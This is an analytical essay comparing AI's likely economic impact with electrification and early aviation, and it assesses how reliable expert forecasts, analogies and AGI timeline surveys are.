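Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power for factory machinery in 1899, 25 percent in 1909, 53 percent in 1919 and 78 percent in 1929. Productivity was slower to rise. The economic historian Paul David (1990) imagined somebody in 1900 noticing electric dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American manufacturers' output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1 percent a year for some three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Those rates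 compound to a gain of less than 35 percent over the thirty years and more than 60 percent over the ten.

Changes in the labor market also contributed. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and by the 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher relative to other prices than a decade before. Employers had more reason to keep good workers and use their time well. David and Wright think these changes and the switch to motors reinforced each other.

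The economist Richard Langlois is more sceptical. In a passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), he points out that productivity grew in many parts of the economy at once. He thinks America's willingness to let new firms destroy old ones may be a better explanation than electricity or the car. David and Wright see the same broad growth as a sign of a common cause, so it can't settle the question. They also found that industries that electrified more got more output from their capital, and that this link grew stronger during the 1920s, which favours electricity. Electricity probably explains a good part of the gain, but saying that factories took forty years to benefit from motors is too simple if the gain also needed a change in wages.

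### Four kinds of delay

| | Aeroplanes | Genome | Factory motors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The device was still poor | The Army's first aeroplane lasted 19 months | A sequence cost millions of dollars | Most motors before 1885 had less than one horsepower |
| Other inventions were missing | Radio beacons, better propellers | Large databases linking DNA to health | Machine tools built for motors, cheap grid power |
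| Organisations had to change | Airlines had to learn to live without mail contracts | Clinics had to learn to use genetic results | Owners had to rearrange or replace factories |
| Safety or regulation | Passengers wouldn't accept a pilot's risks | Drug trials take years | Little delay |

These delays overlapped, so their sum isn't the total delay. Safety could also speed adoption. Motors let owners close the holes in floors and walls that belts had run through, which had also let fires spread, and many insurers cut their premiums.

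The causes of delay matter for forecasting because a better device removes only some of them. Better aeroplanes made airlines safer and more profitable, but even a perfect electric motor in 1900 would still have been driving shafts in a building designed for steam.

### The case that AI will take decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply this history to AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They separate inventing new AI methods from developing products that use them, and both from people's decisions to adopt the products and rearrange their work. Methods can improve very quickly while the later stages lag behind. Narayanan and Kapoor expect large economic effects to take decades.

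Part of their evidence is about safety. They looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. They also describe Epic's tool for warning hospitals of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate when the company tested it, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

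They argue that adoption is slow even where mistakes do little harm. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, which produces text, images or code, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Averaged over all workers, that is 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week.

They also think that AI can't learn many jobs the way it learned chess, by practising at enormous speed. Developers of self-driving cars needed over twenty years, because they couldn't collect data by putting a bad driver on the roads. Much of a company's knowledge is in its employees' heads and has never been written down.

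This explains well why a high score on a test may change little, but the estimate of decades is less certain. It comes mostly from a few earlier technologies, whose delays varied a lot. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025), citing the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, notes that steam raised productivity in Britain only after 1830, because the industries that first used it were a small part of the economy. Computers had a larger effect, and it came sooner. If the delays are getting shorter, AI's delay may be shorter still.

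### Software needs no new factories

Unlike a factory switching to electric motors, a company can start using a language model without tearing anything down, which removes the main cause of delay in David and Wright's account. A company that has built its work around one model can also usually switch to a better one in days, while a factory owner who bought motors in 1900 was stuck with them.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that even when a product reaches everyone at once, people need time to change their habits and learn where it fails. That is true, though changing habits takes less time than replacing buildings.

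A bigger challenge to the analogy is that capable AI might do some of the adapting, whereas electric motors never helped anyone design a factory. AI could write the missing software, work out how to reorganise an office, and train the staff. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within 2 to 10 years AI will begin improving itself and become so capable that Narayanan and Kapoor's limits no longer apply. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, makes the more modest point that effects may be gradual at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies.

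Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will be much better than people working with AI's help. For example, they predicted that AI wouldn't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This doesn't quite refute the prediction, because Narayanan and Kapoor had already said that people often give to charity willingly. But it makes the general claim that people are close to the limit of what's possible look less secure.

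Still, intelligence doesn't remove every delay. If an AI designed a perfect drug tomorrow, the drug would have to go through a trial before it could be used, unless regulators changed the rules. There would be less delay in using AI to reorganise an accounts department.

### Adoption and results in 2026

People have taken up AI quickly, but companies have been slower. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week, less than three years after its release. The share of American firms that told the US Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). That is about 6 percentage points a year, compared with about 3 points a year for the electric share of factory power between 1909 and 1919. The comparison overstates AI's progress,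 because a firm counts as a user even if it uses AI very little.

Customers are also paying a lot for AI. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's sales were running at more than $65 billion a year, and The Business Times put OpenAI's at more than $40 billion. Together, those sales would equal about 0.3 percent of US GDP if every customer were American.

In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) cite early studies of particular tasks, in which AI raised the productivity of call-centre staff by 14 percent and helped programmers finish a task 56 percent faster. They think AI looks more like the dynamo, which led to a long series of other inventions, than the light bulb, which raised productivity once. They think it also looks like the microscope, which made research more productive.

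But there is little sign of AI in company profits so far. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published that August, McKinsey found that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were spreading AI agents through their business, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. This is weaker evidence against AI than it seems, because competition may pass the savings to customers if all the firms in an industry become more efficient. It could also mean that many firms are adding AI without reorganizing their work, as factory owners did in the 1890s when they attached electric motors to their old shafts.

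The best evidence for that comes from programming. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases of finished software by only 30 percent, and that downloads didn't rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). Something other than writing code must be holding up the releases. The earlier formula for how much agents speed up research works here too. If AI makes writing code 2.8 times faster (a rise of 180 percent) and releases go up by 30 percent, the share p of the work that goes into writing code follows from:

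**1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ 2.8) = 1.3, so p ≈ 36 percent**

On these assumptions, the other 64 percent of the work takes as long as before. That work includes deciding what to build, testing it and fixing what users complain about. Some of the extra code may also be for experiments that nobody meant to release. If releases increase but downloads don't, developers may be making things few people want, and faster coding won't fix that.

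Programming also provides the best evidence for fast change. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its products and systems in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Factories took thirty years to make a similar switch to electric power. But Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and few firms have staff who know so much about AI. The share of code Claude wrote also doesn't measure how much of the useful work it did.

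Some employers appear to have begun to adjust. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Other factors could have caused some of that gap, and the researchers found no widespread displacement.

Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that the later stages lag behind, even in software, where the obstacles are lowest. But an estimate of decades looks too long for programming and perhaps for other office work that is easy to check. It is more believable for medicine, where trials take years. None of these figures tests the AI Futures Project's prediction, which is about AI that nobody has built yet.

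### Practical for whom?

How far AI is from practical capability therefore depends on the task and on who must rely on the result. The question is a bit like asking in 1914 whether aeroplanes were practical, when a general and an airline would have given different answers about the same machine.

A made-up example shows how large the difference can be. A task takes a person 60 minutes. An AI model does it almost instantly but fails half the time, and checking the result takes 10 minutes. On average:

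**time needed = checking time + failure rate × cost of a failure**

If the person catches every failure and then does the task by hand, each failure adds 60 minutes. The average time is 10 + 0.5 × 60, or 40 minutes, so the model is worth using, as it would be at any success rate above 17 percent.

Suppose somebody else has the same task, but one failure in twenty gets past the check and takes 100 hours to fix. The average failure then takes 357 minutes to fix (0.95 × 60 + 0.05 × 6,000), and using the model takes more than three hours per task. The model saves this person time only if its success rate is above 86 percent. A programmer with good automatic tests is like the first person, and a hospital pharmacist is closer to the second.

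The second person also needs to know how often the model succeeds on the cases that come up at work. Hospitals that bought Epic's sepsis tool mistakenly thought they knew this.

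## How reliable are experts and analogies as forecasters?

People who quote experts on the future of AI rarely know how often those experts have been right. They tend to cite a few famous mistakes about flight and atomic energy instead, some of which look less foolish in the original text. Studies that count correct forecasts as well as wrong ones are more useful. They suggest that experts forecast poorly when they use judgement alone, and that analogies help somewhat if the forecaster knows several close cases.

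### What the famous sceptics claimed

According to Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*, Wilbur Wright told an audience in Paris in November 1908 that in 1901 he had told Orville that "men would not fly for 50 years". He was recalling the remark seven years later, in a self-deprecating story he told while accepting a medal. In another account, he said a thousand years, on the way home from testing the disappointing 1901 glider. The brothers built their wind tunnel that autumn, so he can't have given up for long.

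The New York Times published an editorial called "Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly" on 9 October 1903, two days after Langley's full-sized machine first fell into the Potomac and 69 days before the Wrights flew. Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* quotes its estimate that developing a flying machine would take "from one million to 10 million years". The writer supposed that evolution needed a thousand years to make a bird with rudimentary wings fly well, or ten thousand if the bird started with no wings, and that mathematicians and mechanics would be a thousand times slower. The estimate was mostly a joke at Langley's expense, but it was also an argument from analogy that used invented figures for the birds and gave no reason for the factor of a thousand.

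The astronomer Simon Newcomb argued seriously against powered flight. Today in Science History dates his essay to a magazine issue of 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the first flight. Newcomb (1906) reprinted the argument in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* more than two years after that flight, and still thought it about as conclusive as a demonstration of a physical fact can be.

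He reasoned that doubling every dimension of a flying machine makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area. A machine small enough for a watch case might carry a button, but larger copies would carry less and less for their weight until they couldn't lift themselves. He also couldn't see how a pilot would land, since the machine would have to travel at several hundred feet per second and would fall if it slowed down. He concluded that flight needed a great discovery, such as a material a hundred times as strong as steel or a way to reverse gravity.

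Newcomb's geometry is right, but lift also grows with the square of the speed, so the larger machine can stay up by flying faster:

**speed needed = √(8 ÷ 4) ≈ 1.4 times the speed of the smaller machine**

If drag stays the same fraction of weight, the larger machine needs about 11 times the power (8 times the weight × 1.4 times the speed) from an engine eight times as heavy. Newcomb therefore had good reason to think that bigger machines need better engines, but not that they can't fly. The Wrights' Flyer had about 510 square feet of wing and flew at about 45 feet per second, far more slowly than he imagined. He had also considered only electric and steam power, and the Flyer burned petrol.

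Newcomb used analogies too. He compared flight to squaring the circle, which people attempted for centuries before mathematicians proved it impossible, but nobody had proved flight impossible. He also claimed that people almost never solve an old problem without discovering something their predecessors had no idea of, yet the Wrights needed no new law of nature. If the petrol engine counts as such a discovery, almost any invention would satisfy his rule.

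In September 1933, The Times reported Ernest Rutherford as saying in a speech that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". He was discussing experiments that fired protons at atoms. Most of the protons missed, so the experiments used far more energy than they released, and he was right that this method would never produce power. Szilard read the report and soon afterwards thought of a chain reaction with neutrons, which doesn't have this problem. Like Newcomb, Rutherford wrongly concluded that a goal was out of reach because the methods he knew about wouldn't achieve it.

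### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, uses cases like these to argue that experts may not see AGI coming. He says that important technologies often "still seem decades away, five years before they show up", sometimes even to the people who are about to build them, and that everyone else gets less warning. He notes that some respected people were still calling aeroplanes impossible four years after the Wrights flew, because news travelled slowly.

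Yudkowsky thinks AGI will have no equivalent of a fire alarm, which lets everyone in a building know that it is time to leave and that nobody will look silly for leaving. He argues that experts judge how far away something is by how hard it looks with the tools they have, so they would call AGI distant whether it was five years away or fifty. He describes asking a panel of experts to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years, and getting a long silence before anyone tried to answer.

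One of his examples is weaker than it sounds. He says that in 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction. Szilard recalled that Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility, and when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by "remote", Fermi said ten percent. Rabi answered that ten percent isn't remote if people may die of it. Things with a ten percent chance happen fairly often, so this wasn't a bad forecast, and Fermi went on to do the experiments.

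The larger problem is that Yudkowsky's examples are all technologies that arrived. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts say 100 inventions are decades away and ten of them arrive within five years. Those ten would all fit Yudkowsky's pattern, because experts thought they were decades away shortly before they appeared. But when experts call a new invention decades away, the chance of seeing it within five years would still be only 10 percent. To make a forecast from his examples, one also has to know how many sceptics were right. Even with the first-year chance of 1/300 that Davidson prefers, someone who says "not this year" would be right nearly every time.

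A narrower version of Yudkowsky's argument still holds despite this objection, though it doesn't show that AGI is likely to come soon. If experts would call AGI distant whether or not it was near, their saying so shouldn't reassure us much, and a 10 percent chance of something very dangerous justifies preparing for it.

### Confident forecasts that came too early

A MetaFilter reader discussing *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* complained that AI had the opposite problem, because people had been calling it ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive. The complaint has some basis. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 1958, he and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer beat the world champion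 in 1997, after about four times as long as they had predicted.

People outside AI made similar mistakes. In 1955, the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that somebody would find a way to control fusion within two decades. Even in flight, some forecasts were too optimistic. In a letter to Octave Chanute on 1 January 1908, Wilbur Wright recalled that two years earlier three leading enthusiasts in France had predicted that somebody there would surpass the Wrights within three months, which hadn't happened.

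In the same letter Wilbur stood by his prediction that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem independently. Twelve days later Henri Farman flew a circle of more than a kilometre near Paris, and in July 1909 Blériot crossed the Channel. The crossing came about three and a half years after the enthusiasts' prediction. A forecast with a vague condition can be defended against almost any outcome. Wilbur could reply that French builders had heard about his gliders and had watched him fly in 1908, so they hadn't solved the problem independently.

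A few researchers have tried to count forecasts of both kinds. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright checked the list in 2002 and judged that fewer than half had arrived in time, although about 80 percent of those in computing and communications had. This is a much better test than a collection of quotations, because Kahn and Wiener wrote the list in advance and Albright scored all of it. The result suggests that forecasters expect too much too soon, with computing a partial exception.

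In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 dated predictions of when AI would match people. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years away, whichever decade they came from. Experts' predictions followed much the same pattern as everyone else's. Most of the dates hadn't yet passed, so Armstrong and Sotala couldn't say how many would turn out right, but predictions that give a similar wait decade after decade probably don't reflect much knowledge.

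### Testing analogies on real conflicts

Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting methods, suspected that people look for an analogy that supports what they already think and then stop. Their 2004 draft of *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* gives the example of an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved the refinery, its officials relied on a comparison with one port, Milford Haven in Wales. Critics objected that Milford Haven hadn't operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a tanker ran aground there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

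To test whether a stricter method would work better, they chose eight real conflicts and disguised most of them. In one, artists occupied a gallery to demand money from their government. In another, troops gathered at a border because of a new dam. Others included a nurses' pay dispute and a hostile takeover. They described each conflict in up to two pages and listed three to six possible outcomes. They recruited experts mainly through mailing lists for people who work on conflicts or forecasting.

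Some experts simply chose the outcome they thought most likely. The others first listed similar cases they knew of, wrote down how each resembled and differed from the conflict, and scored its similarity from 0 to 10. They also said which outcome on the list best matched the way each case had ended. Green and Armstrong then ignored the experts' own predictions and took the outcome of whichever case had the highest score. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, published the main results, and the draft gives the number of forecasts:

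| Method | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | – | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 106 | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all experts who had any | 97 | 46% |
| Experts with one analogy | 53 | 38% |
| Experts with two or more | 44 | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

Structured analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts. The exception was the nurses' dispute, where unaided experts were right 73 percent of the time and structured analogies 57 percent. The biggest gain was in the dam dispute, where accuracy rose from 50 to 92 percent. Without that conflict, the average advantage falls from 14 percentage points to about 10.

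Following the analogies mattered. In 22 cases the experts made a prediction that contradicted the outcomes of their own analogies, and only 25 percent of those predictions were correct. The rule would have got 45 percent of them right. Discussing the problem with colleagues didn't help, and neither did long experience of managing conflicts. Knowing particular cases well did seem to help.

Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, compared the 106 expert forecasts with 169 by novices and found that the experts did hardly any better. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that forecasts made with high confidence were right less often (28 percent) than those made with low confidence (41 percent).

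The 60 percent figure is uncertain, because with 23 forecasts the true rate could easily be anywhere between 40 and 80 percent. Green and Armstrong also didn't assign experts to methods at random. Experts who could think of several cases may have been more careful, or may have been forecasting more ordinary conflicts that were easier to predict.

There are good reasons to doubt that the results carry over to technology. Strikes and takeovers are common, so an expert may have lived through several, including unremarkable ones that others have forgotten. They also end within months, and in only a few ways. A forecaster of AGI has to name a date instead of choosing from a list of outcomes, and nobody has direct experience of a close case. Most people know inventions like the aeroplane only from books. The experiment supports looking for several cases before making a forecast, but it did not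 measure the accuracy of predictions about AI.

The little evidence from other fields is mixed. In one test, a computer program that forecast the effect of sales promotions from similar past promotions did no better than an experienced buyer. In another, students predicted when they would finish a computer assignment. Those who first thought about similar past assignments were twice as likely as the others to finish by the time they had predicted.

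### Forecasting construction projects

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once worked with a small team to develop a school course on decision making. He asked everyone how long the team needed to prepare a proposal for Israel's education ministry, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then he asked a member who had long experience of such projects how similar teams had done. The man recalled that about 40 percent had given up and that none of the rest had finished in under seven years. He also thought that this team was below average. The team took eight years. The man had known how other teams had done and how this one compared when he made his own estimate, but he hadn't used that knowledge until Kahneman asked.

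Planners who use reference-class forecasting ask that question every time. In a 2002 study, Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared the estimated and final costs of 258 transport projects. Costs exceeded the estimates by 28 percent on average, and by 45 percent for railways. In 2004 Flyvbjerg helped the British government use such records to set standard percentages to add to new estimates. Railway planners were to add 40 percent if they could accept a 50 percent chance of overspending, and 57 percent if they could accept only a 20 percent chance.

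Planners applied this to a proposed tram line in Edinburgh, with a basic estimate of £255 million:

**255 × 1.40 = £357 million, or 255 × 1.57 ≈ £400 million**

The line's promoters had allowed £320 million, including a margin for unexpected costs. No one can check which figure was right, because Edinburgh later built a different line that combined parts of two planned routes. That line cost £776 million, against a budget of £545 million.

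Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke made a broader comparison in 2016, using records of real projects. They found that forecasts of cost and duration based on reference classes were more accurate than those from the usual methods, which build a forecast from a project's own tasks and progress. Other researchers dispute the size of the overruns. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui point out that an overrun looks much larger when measured from an early estimate, before anyone has designed the project in detail, than from the signed contract.

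The method works for railways because hundreds of cities have built them, and each new railway has a defined route and a known way of building it. A company could use the same method today to forecast the cost of a data centre. AGI has no comparable class, and Davidson's most relevant class contains only 11 successful efforts. Leaving out failures also matters more for research than for railways. In Kahneman's example, a forecaster who counted only finished courses would have missed the 40 percent chance of never finishing.

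### Is the dispute about AI really a dispute about history?

With so few close cases, people have to rely heavily on their general view of how technology develops. Fisher and Severini think this explains most of the disagreement between what they call "transformationalists", who expect AI to transform society, and "skeptics". In their view, the two sides differ over whether intelligence has to be biological, how far into the past and future one can sensibly extend a trend, and whether progress will speed up, hold steady or stall. They say science can't settle any of these questions.

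Some forecasters have chosen a curve and trusted it too much. The historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal output, and in 1909 predicted that the speed of progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, prefers S-shaped curves, which level off. In 2005 he fitted one to internet use and predicted that it would settle at about 72 percent of people, but it is now around 92 percent in the United States. Neither Adams nor Modis had a good reason for his forecast beyond the shape of the data.

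Fisher and Severini are right that expertise in building AI doesn't give someone special knowledge of how long societies take to change. They also point out that believing AGI is inevitable can help bring it about, because companies and governments that believe this will race to be first.

But they are wrong to say that people who expect AGI soon must believe technology will keep progressing exponentially. Kokotajlo's argument requires only that computing power grow enough to pass a milestone, after which growth could stop. They also cite research by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues suggesting that research productivity halves about every 13 years, and they treat this as evidence against exponential progress. But Bloom's team found that chip density kept doubling anyway, because the industry employed 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Whether AI can supply the extra researchers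 is partly a technical question that laboratories can test.

Many smaller disagreements are factual too. People can forecast test scores, time horizons, sales or hours of use a year ahead and find out who was right. Someone may base their expectations for 2050 on a general view of history, but they should abandon that view if forecasts based on it repeatedly fail over shorter periods.

### AGI forecasts in 2026

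Metaculus, a website that scores people's forecasts, has two questions about AGI. On the easier one, people forecast when a single system will pass a set of tests that includes a conversation test, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The harder one adds a tougher conversation test, expert-level questions, programming and a task in which a robot assembles a model car. A July 2026 copy of the site's question list gives median dates for both.

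The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts and, separately, a group of "superforecasters" with excellent records on other questions. Its definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues report included two further questions.

| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Event | Median date |
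|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, about 1,800 people | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, about 1,900 people | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters | 2026 | Institute's definition of AGI | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Expert panel | 2026 | Institute's definition of AGI | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines beat people at every task | 2047 |
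| AI researchers | 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

The expert panel's date is easy to misread, because it assumes that AGI arrives this century, to which the median expert gives an 80 percent chance. As a rough combination of the two answers, the chance of AGI by 2050 is:

**0.80 × 0.50 = 40 percent**

People at AI laboratories generally expect faster progress. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI system building its own successor without human involvement at about 30 percent by 2027 and 60 percent by the end of 2028. He sees unpublished work, but his company benefits if people believe him.

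Survey results depend on who replies. Fisher and Severini note that in the survey behind Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, only 31 percent of those asked responded, and about 68 percent of respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run. Forecasts also change quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that beat people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

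Several recent forecasts of AI's test results were much too low. In 2021, forecasters hired by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt expected the best model to score about 13 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022, but it scored 50 percent. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and AI experts 8.6 percent, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute says that recent results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

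Forecasts of when AI will take over human work have tended to be too early. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would be better than them within five years, or possibly ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists and need more of them. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. Fourteen months later, by Anthropic's own count, AI was writing a little over 80 percent of the company's code.

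These are a few examples rather than a systematic count, so they have the same weakness as the quotations about flight. But the pattern fits earlier inventions, where better devices often came quickly and changes in how people worked took longer. This pattern is a reason to move forecasts of AI's abilities earlier without moving forecasts of its economic effects by the same amount.

### How to use an analogy

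Someone who wants to use an old technology to forecast AI can avoid the worst mistakes with a short procedure:

1. **Name the claim.** Say whether the old case is supposed to show that something is possible, when it will happen, how to do it, or how progress will go.
2. **List differences before similarities.** People who start with similarities often stop looking once they have a few.
3. **Find an opposite case.** Look for a technology with the same important features that turned out the other way, and work out why.
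4. **State what would count against it.** Choose an observation and a date before the results come in.

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 comparison of AI with electricity is a good test of forecasting by analogy. They claim that large economic effects will take decades, because organisations are slow to change. The claim doesn't cover when anyone will build AGI.

The main differences are that companies can adopt software without replacing buildings, and that AI may help with its own adoption. Models also change within months, so a company may put off reorganising until it knows what the next one can do, which would slow adoption. The main similarity is that early users added both technologies to existing ways of working and gained little.

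By contrast, American industry changed quickly during the Second World War. Car makers stopped producing civilian cars in February 1942 and converted their factories to war work, much of it within a year. US output of military aircraft rose from about 19,000 in 1941 to about 96,000 in 1944. These companies had a guaranteed customer and weren't allowed to carry on as before, whereas the owner of a steam-powered factory in 1900 could make money for years without changing anything. So large organisations can reorganise quickly when they have to. The comparison with electricity is a good guide to AI only if most firms can delay changing and still make money, and it becomes less reliable if competitors that use AI well start taking their customers.

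Productivity growth offers a test of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI will take decades to transform the economy. American output per hour of work has grown by roughly 2 percent a year since the Second World War. If it grew by more than 4 percent a year from 2028 to 2033, and recovery from a recession didn't explain the rise, the claim would look wrong. If growth stayed near 2 percent, the claim would have passed a fair test, and people who expect AI to transform the economy within a few years would need to explain why growth hadn't risen. These thresholds are a matter of judgement, and someone who disagrees can write down others now. Programming should show the effect first, so a large rise in the amount of new software that people download and keep using would be early evidence against the claim.
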